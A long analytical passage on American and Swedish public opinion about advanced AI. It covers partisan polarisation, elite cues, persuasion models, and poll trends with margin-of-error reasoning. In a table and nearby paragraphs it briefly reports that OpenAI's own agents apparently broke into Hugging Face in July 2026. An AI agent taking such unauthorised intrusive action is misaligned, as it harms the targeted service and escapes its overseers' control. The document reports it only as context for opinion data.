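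Policy views changed less reliably. Compared with an unrelated writing task, support for satellite cybersecurity measures rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Making superintelligence feel close might likewise leave people's views on a moratorium unchanged. The technique also gives the system's designers considerable influence, because the system supplies the details that make one future seem real.

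### Whether the effects last

A message matters politically only if its effect lasts until people vote or talk to their representatives. Hoes and Gilardi let each person take part in only one of their studies and did not question anyone again. Trippenbach and colleagues completed their fieldwork in two days. Kestin and Soares gave the second survey straight after the event, and Engagious reports no later interviews. None of these studies can show whether, a month later, opinions had returned to where they began.

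To measure how much of a message's effect lasts, researchers have to question both the message group and the control group again after several weeks. They need the control group because news can change everyone's views in the meantime. If a message first raised concern by 0.28 points and the groups still differed by 0.07 a month later, a quarter of the effect would have lasted. Researchers would also have to check that people who disliked the message had not dropped out.

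Annenberg's repeated survey showed that researchers can find the same people again, though Annenberg gave them no messages to read. The Harvard organisers can't find individual respondents again because they collected the answers anonymously.

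## Whether opinion on advanced AI is polarising

Experiments on messages usually report an average effect, which can hide a division between groups. If an article about superintelligence made Democrats more worried and Republicans less worried by the same amount, the average would not change. Commentators who call AI polarising may mean this kind of division between parties, but people also use the word in other senses.

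### Four meanings of polarisation

Each meaning needs its own evidence:

- Opinion is widely spread when large numbers of people hold opposed views. A single good survey can show this.
- Opinion moves to the extremes when the middle shrinks and both ends grow. Researchers have to ask the same question at least twice, with answers that separate strong views from mild ones.
- Opinion aligns with party when a person's party helps predict the person's view. Political scientists call this partisan sorting, and the evidence is a gap between the parties that grows over time.
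- Hostility between camps, or affective polarisation, is dislike of the people on the other side. Surveys measure it by asking how warmly people feel towards their opponents, or whether they would mind one marrying into the family.

In a hypothetical town of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, 50 people want a moratorium on superintelligence and 50 do not. Opinion is as widely spread as it can be, whichever party the supporters belong to. Party is unrelated to opinion if 25 supporters belong to each party, but it predicts everyone's view if all 50 are Democrats. The residents might get on well in either case.

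### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be the more worried party. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
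| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The partisan gap in 2026 was half as wide as in 2021, so party predicted people's answers less well than it had five years earlier. Expectations about jobs reversed in the same way. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. By 2026, 68 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats did.

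Republican concern fell by 10 points after 2023, but nine of those points went to "equally concerned and excited" rather than "more excited", which gained one. Most of the change in both parties came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed.

Worry about AI has become more common and more intense in the country as a whole, so opinion has not moved towards both extremes. In Pew's surveys, the "more concerned" share of adults rose from 37 to 52 percent between 2021 and 2026, while the "more excited" share fell from 18 to 9 percent. Pew's answer options do not separate strong worry from mild worry, but a Fox News poll did so in December 2025. In that poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The rise was larger, at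 13 points, among liberals and among voters under 30.

### Why polls disagree about the party gap

In June 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) called AI "relatively nonpartisan". In its October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers about risk. In September 2026, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults and found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

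Other polls fall in between. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows a modest gap in expectations of harm to the country. In May, YouGov (2026) found modest gaps in views on the pace of development and in long-term pessimism. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a September poll, shows a much larger gap.

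| Survey | View of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | High risk to society | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Negative impact on the country | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Pessimistic about long-term effects | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
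| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The party gap in the Annenberg survey could be due to chance alone, because its margin of error is about ±7 points if weighting reduces precision as much within each party as in the whole sample. The AP-NORC gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about ±7 points even with only 600 respondents from each party.

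The parties may have moved apart within a year, but only the two questions about speed in the table are similar enough to compare. On these, the Democratic shares are almost identical, whereas the Republican share was 14 points lower in September than in May. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump had meanwhile opposed slowing AI, saying that a slowdown would help China. The two polls came from different organisations with different panels, so AP-NORC would have to repeat its own question to show how much Republican opinion had changed.

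Part of the disagreement comes from the questions. When people are asked about the speed of AI development rather than its risk to society, they may judge the present government as well as the technology. A Republican who trusts Trump can think AI is dangerous and still believe that he has set the right pace.

Polling on trust in government fits this explanation. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the parties were equally concerned, but that Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (54 percent did). Fox News (2026) found in January that 57 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in federal regulation of AI, compared with 36 percent of all voters. CBS News reports that Republicans were divided on a similar question, while most Democrats were doubtful.

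About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. Questions about goals divide people only if somebody opposes the goal, and few people want AI out of control, so this agreement is weak evidence of how they would choose between control and speed. The parties differed on goals they already disagreed on before AI became prominent. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more to the environment.

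Eom and colleagues also found a wider partisan gap over federal funding for AI research than over industry funding. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans supported industry funding, a gap of 4 points, while 54 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans supported federal funding, a gap of 9 points.

Majorities of both parties still favour more regulation. In early 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that most Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported government review of the most advanced models before release. On the question closest to superintelligence, reported in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*,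 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

Even with AP-NORC's 22-point gap between the parties, most of the disagreement is within them. If the parties were the same size and independents were left out, party would account for only about 5 percent of the variance in whether people say "too fast".

A party gap can also have causes other than politics. According to *The Politics of AI*, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans reported using AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for education. Age may similarly contribute to the party gap in worry about AI. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44 percent of those aged 65 and over. Axios (2026) suggests that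 part of the new Democratic worry is young people's anxiety about entry-level jobs, since younger voters lean left. Researchers could test this by comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age.

### Wide disagreement about superintelligence in Sweden

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 adults in Sweden, conducted between June and October 2024. About a third (33.9 percent) thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Opinion on this question was widely spread, with a variance about 90 percent of the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, which occurs when people split evenly.

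The researchers then applied latent class analysis, the method behind Stone's six British mindsets, to five of their yes-or-no questions and settled on three groups, or classes. The method assumes that within a class, knowing one of a person's answers doesn't help predict the others, so answers are correlated across the whole population only because the classes differ.

| Expected result of AI | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
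|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Much better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

Uncontrollable superintelligence was expected by 11 percent of optimists and 65 percent of ambivalents. An optimist has about a 2 percent chance of expecting both this and mass unemployment (0.11 × 0.21), and an ambivalent about a 46 percent chance (0.65 × 0.70). Allowing for the size of the two classes, someone who expects both is about 18 times as likely to be an ambivalent as an optimist.

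The gap between 11 and 65 percent is weaker evidence of polarisation than it looks, because the software used the superintelligence question to form the classes and its method is to find groups that differ on such questions. It can also divide people into classes when their views actually vary continuously. Three classes scored best on one statistical measure and four on another, and Fors Connolly and colleagues chose three partly because they were easier to interpret. The more reliable finding is that Swedes who expect machines to escape control also tend to expect damage to jobs and democracy, though most of them look forward to the medical advances.

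Education predicted class membership best. Swedes with post-secondary education had 1.69 times the odds of less educated Swedes of being optimists instead of ambivalents. The analysis did not include party support, so it can't show whether supporters of different Swedish parties disagree about superintelligence. A single survey also can't show whether the classes' views are diverging. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to do so.

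### Hostility between camps

None of these surveys asked people who fear superintelligence what they think of people who don't, so there is no direct evidence of hostility between the two groups. The nearest evidence is a widening partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation score, which according to Axios was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. That gap doesn't show how people feel about those who use the company's products.

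People also seem reluctant to trust their own party on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. That share would probably be higher if views on AI had become a sign of party loyalty.

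### What party leaders can do

The best-known account of how issues become partisan is the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that most people follow elite cues, which are signals from a party or trusted leader, instead of studying an issue themselves. People are influenced only by cues that reach them, and they accept cues more readily from their own side. When polled, they answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first.

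Zaller's theory predicts that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely move in the same direction. When leaders disagree, the most attentive liberals and conservatives move apart first, because they hear the messages and know who sent them. Pew's finding that liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans changed most while moderates did not change fits this fairly well, although strong ideology is only a rough measure of attention to politics.

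Trump's support for rapid development is the obvious cue for Republicans to worry less about AI. In a 2017 experiment, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found that many Republicans moved towards a policy, whether conservative or liberal, when they learned that Trump supported it. But his stance can't explain the whole trend, because Republican concern had already fallen from 59 to 55 percent by 2024, before he returned to office.

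In one case, the cue seems to have failed. Anthropic angered the administration in early 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet its reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties in the poll Axios reports. Zaller's account may explain this, since many Americans know too little about Anthropic to have noticed the dispute.

Party cues on AI are harder to read when leaders cut across party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, have both attacked the rush to build more powerful AI. A conservative who follows both Bannon and Trump cannot easily tell which position belongs to his side. A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a critic of Republican leaders' attempts to block state AI laws, suggests that voters are receptive to the dissenters. Voters agreed more strongly with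 statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Trump voters in Republican states also said they would oppose Republican candidates who promoted faster development, though voters often keep supporting their party after it does things they told pollsters they would oppose.

Such leaders can delay partisan alignment for as long as their supporters keep hearing them, but they probably can't prevent it if one party makes faster AI development a test of loyalty and the other campaigns against it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found an early partisan gap among elected officials. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, even though both expected fairly similar effects from AI. The gap showed some sign of narrowing, because by 2023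 most Republican officials supported regulation too.

### When balanced information divides people

People can also divide without instructions from a leader. Dan Kahan and colleagues call this cultural cognition, the tendency to judge a risk in whatever way fits one's group values. In a 2009 experiment, they studied opinion on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of molecules, because most Americans knew almost nothing about it.

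The researchers first measured whether people preferred clear social ranks or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. They then randomly assigned more than 1,800 participants to read either a sentence or two about nanotechnology or a longer, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks. Among those who read the short description, people with opposed values judged the technology in much the same way. Among those who read the balanced account, people who favoured rank and individual freedom became more positive, while people who favoured equality and community became more negative.

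Kahan's participants picked out different parts of the same text, which suggests that balanced information may not produce agreement about superintelligence. They read alone, however, and people who also discuss an issue in a well-run forum often end up less divided.

AI may also fit these values less neatly than nanotechnology did. People who put equality first may fear that a few companies will own the machines, while those who value tradition and rank may resent machines that displace human authority. People who value individual freedom could support letting companies innovate or could resist surveillance. Kahan's experiment shows that opinion can divide, but nanotechnology never became a major party issue in the United States.

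Some evidence suggests that arguments about AI policy don't set the parties against each other. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities of both parties supported five proposals for regulation, although respondents also found the argument about harm to innovation persuasive. But the size of those majorities could still differ widely between the parties, and without a comparison group that read no arguments, the survey cannot show whether the arguments widened or narrowed that gap.

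### Climate change and genetically modified food

Climate change shows how far a party gap can grow. In the late 1990s, nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. Over that period, party leaders took opposing sides over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and fossil-fuel interests promoted doubt about the science. The proposed remedies also involved taxes and regulation, which many conservatives already disliked.

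Americans disagreed about genetically modified food for decades without dividing by party. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten people in each party thought such foods were worse for health than other foods. Leaders of the two parties mostly didn't campaign against each other on the subject, and Congress passed a labelling law that year with votes from both parties.

AI resembles climate change in that a profitable industry opposes some of the proposed rules and the President has taken a side, but its critics come from both parties, as they do with genetically modified food. The party gap also remains small by the standards of environmental politics. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, reports that in a 2025 poll Democrats worried more than Republicans about the environmental impact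 of every industry covered, and that the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

The subject that campaigns choose could therefore strongly affect how polarised opinion on AI becomes. Campaigning on the electricity use and emissions of data centres would bring the existing divide over climate into the AI debate. There is already agreement on keeping machines under control, though it may not last once somebody proposes a rule that costs money or slows American companies.

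### A model in which leaders want a divided public

Cheaper persuasion might give leaders a reason to divide the public on purpose. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) explores this with a mathematical model in which an elite chooses between two policies in each period and needs the support of at least half the public. The policy it prefers depends on circumstances that change at random. The elite gains *H* if it enacts that policy, and it can pay to move public opinion. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it 10.

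In some of his calculations, Kunievsky assumes that the cost is *k* times the square of the distance. An elite with no future to consider will then move opinion by at most

$$\Delta = \sqrt{H/k}$$

Suppose *H* is 1 and *k* is 16, so the limit is 0.25, or 25 points. If 80 percent of the public opposes an elite's policy, the elite would have to move opinion by 30 points. That would cost 16 × 0.3², or 1.44, which is more than the policy is worth. If AI lowers *k* to 4, the cost falls to 0.36 and the elite goes ahead.

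An elite that considers the future has another reason to act, because it doesn't know which policy it will want next and an evenly split public is the easiest to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, and easier persuasion speeds this up.

Two rival elites that take turns in power can instead have a reason to build a broad consensus. With *k* at 16, an elite that has 75 percent of the public behind its policy is safe, because overturning that majority would bring its rival no net gain. With *k* at 4, the rival could overturn even unanimous support without a net loss, so consensus offers no protection. When Kunievsky solved the long version of this game by computer, opinion again split evenly if persuasion took very few resources.

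The model uses no data on real leaders or voters. It assumes that whoever governs can move opinion by a chosen amount, that the opposition cannot persuade anyone until its turn in power, and that voters never notice or resent the effort. It therefore excludes persuaders outside government, such as Sanders or Bannon. Kunievsky also omits the harm polarisation does to society, such as political violence, which might deter a leader affected by it.

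He defines polarisation only by how evenly the public splits. The imaginary town with 25 supporters of a moratorium in each party would count as fully polarised, even though its parties agree and its people like each other. So the model could be right about leaders' incentives without explaining why Democrats and Republicans now differ over the speed of AI.

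## How opinion has moved over time

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, as Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In early October, 62 percent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. About a week later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33 percent of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction.

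These figures can't establish whether fear has fallen, although they appear to show a rapid fall when put in date order. They come from different questions, and people can be concerned about a danger, or think it possible, without considering the risk high. Measuring a change in opinion requires repeating the same question with similar samples. Researchers have rarely done this for superintelligence, so most of the evidence is about AI in general.

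### Thirty years of news coverage

Surveys about AI don't go back far enough to show a trend over several decades. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used New York Times articles instead. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than three million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked any hopes or fears from a fixed list. The singularity was on the list twice, as a hope for benefits such as immortality and as a fear that machines would replace or kill people.

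Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles mentioning a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Hopes for AI in healthcare also grew.

The tripling is based on small numbers, since Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or about eight a year. They counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of those it selected did not express the concern. A steady error of that kind would not create a trend, but it makes the size of the increase uncertain. Newspaper articles show what journalists and their sources said, which may have led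 public opinion, followed it or had little to do with it.

### The 2018 baseline and the arrival of ChatGPT

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that is the usual starting point for tracking American opinion. Respondents first read a short definition of AI with five examples, drawn at random from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. Forty-one percent then supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it, 28 percent were neutral and 10 percent didn't know.

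Americans were less enthusiastic about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Four years before ChatGPT was released, 31 percent supported developing it and 27 percent opposed it. Twenty-six percent expected it to be good on balance, while 34 percent expected it to be harmful, including 12 percent who thought it would be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction.

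The 2018 survey is a baseline only for later surveys that repeat its questions. Zhang and Dafoe cite a poll from the same year by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work and live. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, 17 or 18 percent said AI's effect on the country would be positive. The difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of how optimism changed, because about a third of Annenberg's respondents chose "equal", an answer that the 2018 poll apparently did not offer.

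The Sentience Institute repeated the questions in its AIMS survey, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 1,232 American adults surveyed in late 2021 with those of 1,169 different adults surveyed in April and May 2023. Between the two waves, a Google engineer argued publicly that the company's chatbot was sentient, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and leading academics and executives signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. People felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023, but they also showed more moral concern for it. By 2023, 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans.

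People also expected sentient AI to arrive sooner, although the median estimate was five years in both waves, which moves the expected date from about 2026 to about 2028. Sentience is different from superintelligence, since a machine might have feelings without being more intelligent than humans. Anthis and colleagues asked when AGI would arrive only once, in a 2023 supplement, so their data can't show whether people had come to expect it sooner.

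### Pew's series since 2021

The longest regular series on American feelings about AI is the question about concern and excitement from the Pew Research Center. The results for all adults are:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
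| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. Saying that concern has risen from 37 to 52 percent since 2021 is correct, but might make readers think the rise was steady.

Pew's wording varied slightly. According to Roser, the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. He describes this wording only for 2021, and the 2022 result was almost the same, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the jump in 2023.

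The total has been flat since then, but concern among young adults has risen substantially. In 2021, 31 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited. That share was 39 percent in 2024, according to Beril's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Tynes reports in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI* that it rose from 47 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

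If under-30s are a fifth of adults, their 16-point rise in concern since 2024 would by itself have added about 3 points to the national figure. The figure rose by only 1 point, which implies that concern among adults aged 30 and over fell by about 3 points. A fall that small could be due to chance or rounding, but the calculation shows that a national average can barely change even when opinion in one age group shifts substantially.

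### A turn in 2025

Annual surveys can't show the month in which opinion turned. Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built an automated system that surveys 11 new people every day. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the answers of 8,551 Americans between April 2024 and the end of May 2026. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones converts the answers to a scale from –3 to +3.

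Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones's best-fitting pair of straight lines shows support rising by 0.41 points a year until about April 2025, then falling more than twice as fast. He calls this analysis speculative, and other ways of smoothing the daily figures could move the turning point.

The published margins of about ±0.05 on the two averages look too narrow, because each average is based on only about 330 people. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which would not be unusual on this scale, the margin would be about ±0.17 for each average and ±0.24 for the difference between them. Chance alone would still be unlikely to produce a fall of 0.53. Despite the fall, the average respondent in May 2026 leaned slightly towards further development.

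Jones adapted his statement from Zhang and Dafoe's question. They asked how much people supported or opposed developing AI, while he asks whether people agree with a statement of support, which invites agreement bias. In an earlier weekly survey, Jones had used a question much closer to theirs. Its average in April 2022 was 4.48 on a 1-to-7 scale, equivalent to +0.48 on the newer scale. Support may have doubled between 2022 and 2024, or the new wording may have raised the average. The tracker is good evidence of change since April 2024, but its results can't be combined with those from 2018 or 2022 into a single trend.

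Attitudes toward AI worsened at about the same time in polling by Gallup and Bentley University. After two years of improvement, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The 2026 survey had 3,270 respondents. If the 2025 survey was about as large, the margin of error on the change would be between 2 and 3 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

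Pew's figures dipped to 50 percent in 2025 and returned to 52 percent in 2026. That would fit a mild improvement followed by a reversal, though changes this small prove nothing on their own. The other two series turned well before the most dramatic events of 2026.

### The events of 2026

The table sets the main events that might have changed opinion beside the surveys best placed to detect an effect.

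| When | What happened | Surveys before and after |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Pew and AIMS, 2021 and 2023 |
| March 2023 | An open letter called for a six-month pause | AIMS, 2021 and April–May 2023 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Annenberg, ending 19 July; Reuters/Ipsos, August |
| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction, and AI leaders called for a slowdown | Reuters/Ipsos, August and 17–20 September |
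| Late September 2026 | Six AI developers agreed to voluntary safety principles | Reuters/Ipsos, September and early October |

Annenberg's two survey waves came too early to measure how the break-in affected opinion. The second ran from 16 June to 19 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July, the day after the second wave ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

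The public's general outlook on AI changed little between the two waves in the first half of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41.9 percent expected AI's impact on the country to be negative in February and March, and 39.5 percent in June and July. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the share fell 1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. A large increase in pessimism during those months is therefore unlikely.

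In the same survey, Americans' opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, while their expectations of what AI will do to the country evidently did not change. Comparing the two full samples gives a margin of error of about ±4.9 points on the rise in opposition. Comparing only the answers of people interviewed both times reduces it to about ±3.6, because differences between the people in the two samples no longer add to the error.

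In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. This was the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Sixty-nine percent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55 percent thought slowing down would be a good thing.

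In the poll that ended on 5 October, 62 percent of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA. This is the repeated question closest to the singularity, and it shows no effect of the break-in, the resignation or the calls for a slowdown. However, the question can miss large changes in opinion, because a voter who raised her estimate of the danger from 2 to 20 percent could say both times that it "could" happen.

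Opposition to letting AI choose the targets of military strikes did rise, from 49 percent of voters in August 2025 to 57 percent in October. The October poll included 3,526 registered voters. Even if the earlier one had only 3,000, the margin of error on the change would be about ±2.4 points before accounting for weighting. The American military's use of AI in Iran became news between the polls, which may have made the question less abstract. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* gives the August 2025 figure as 48 percent, presumably because it covers all adults instead of voters. Mismatches like this can add a point or two to an apparent trend.

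Reuters/Ipsos polled voters again in November. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 26 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. That result mixes opinions of AI with opinions of Trump, so it doesn't continue the series on AI's impact.

### Whether a rise of three points means anything

The September poll invites the conclusion that the summer's events turned people against AI. Whether 36 and 39 percent really differ depends on the margin of error on the change, which is larger than the margin on either poll because chance affects both:

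$$\text{margin on the change} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of respondents. If the August poll also had about 1,277 respondents, the two terms under the root are 0.2304/1,277 and 0.2379/1,277, and the margin is ±3.8 points, which is larger than the observed rise of 3 points. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12 percent of the time.

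Weighting would widen the margin further, to nearly ±5 points with a design effect like Annenberg's. To distinguish a 3-point rise from chance, Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 respondents in each poll without weighting, and well over 3,000 with it.

"Highest since March" is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it seems. If the pollsters asked the question every month, September was the seventh reading, and the latest of seven readings will be the highest about one time in seven even when opinion hasn't changed.

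Opinion may still have moved. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, and a rise of 7 points in one month would be important. Two or three more readings near 39 percent would be much better evidence of a change than this single difference.

### What might explain the changes

Events are the best explanation for the jump in 2023. Pew and AIMS, using different questions and samples, both recorded a change across the months when ChatGPT appeared. Neither survey can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings that followed, and the open letter calling for a pause came out only weeks before the second AIMS wave. Events explain the turn in 2025 less well, because no single incident stands out and the decline in Jones's data continued for more than a year.

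According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, while concern about AI was 52 percent in both years. This suggests that using a chatbot does not reliably make people more positive about AI, even though regular users are more optimistic than everyone else. People who liked the idea of AI probably tried it first, while later users include some whose employers or teachers expected them to use it. Use could also have had a small positive effect that bad news cancelled out.

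The effect of greater media attention on opinion is hard to separate from the effect of the events that journalists report. Annenberg's researchers provided a partial check by asking how much people had heard about AI. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78 percent in the spring and 76 percent in the summer. Expectations also stayed about the same, so the data don't show whether attention affects them.

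Fear of job losses seems to best explain the recent changes in concern about AI among particular groups, because concern grew in the groups whose expectations about jobs worsened most. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61 to 73 percent, and general concern about AI rose too. Both measures also rose among Democrats but fell slightly among Republicans.

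That pattern doesn't show whether the dislike of AI or the pessimism came first, because someone who comes to dislike AI may then start believing every pessimistic forecast about it. Young people also worry about more than their own pay. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring wave, 29 percent of those aged 18 to 29 worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49. In the summer, 67 percent of the youngest group expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35 percent of people aged 65 and over.

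Americans seem to have been less anxious about the early internet than they are about AI, which is some evidence that novelty alone doesn't explain the present anxiety. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, compared the two in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In 1999, when about 40 percent of Americans used the internet, 62 percent told Pew that they liked having access to so much information. Yam recalled some worries about privacy and slow connections, but nothing like the current anxiety about AI. She pointed out that people chose to go online but may not know when they are dealing with AI, and that films had prepared them to fear it. The comparison is loose because Pew asked different questions in 1999.

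Finally, a trend can appear because different people are answering. Annenberg largely ruled this out by surveying the same people again. Jones can't rule it out, because he recruits new respondents each day from about 90,000 eligible users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. If keen early users of AI left the site, or people losing online work to AI joined it, average support would fall without anyone changing their mind. But Gallup found a similar turn using a randomly recruited panel, so changes in who uses Prolific are less likely to explain the whole decline.

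### Why series can point in different directions

Between 2023 and 2025, Gallup's respondents became more positive about AI, while Pew's barely changed. Jones's respondents became less supportive from early 2025 to early 2026, and Annenberg's became, if anything, slightly less pessimistic between the spring and summer of 2026. These results could all be accurate because the surveys cover different periods and measure different things. For example, a person can feel as anxious as before about AI in daily life, which Pew asks about, and still decide that AI is doing more good than harm.

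Answers to questions about AI's present and future effects can also change differently over time. Reuters/Ipsos asks what impact AI is having now, while Annenberg asks about the next ten years. Someone who has long expected AI to destroy jobs and then sees it happen would switch to "negative" in the Reuters/Ipsos survey but give the same answer as before in the Annenberg survey.

How a poll treats undecided people also affects what a shift in its results means. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent said "negative" and 11 percent "positive", so half were unsure or gave no answer. The negative share could rise by several points as these people made up their minds, even if no one who had said "positive" changed their answer. In the October poll for ABC News, nearly everyone chose "good" or "bad", so a rise in one answer would have to come almost entirely from the other.

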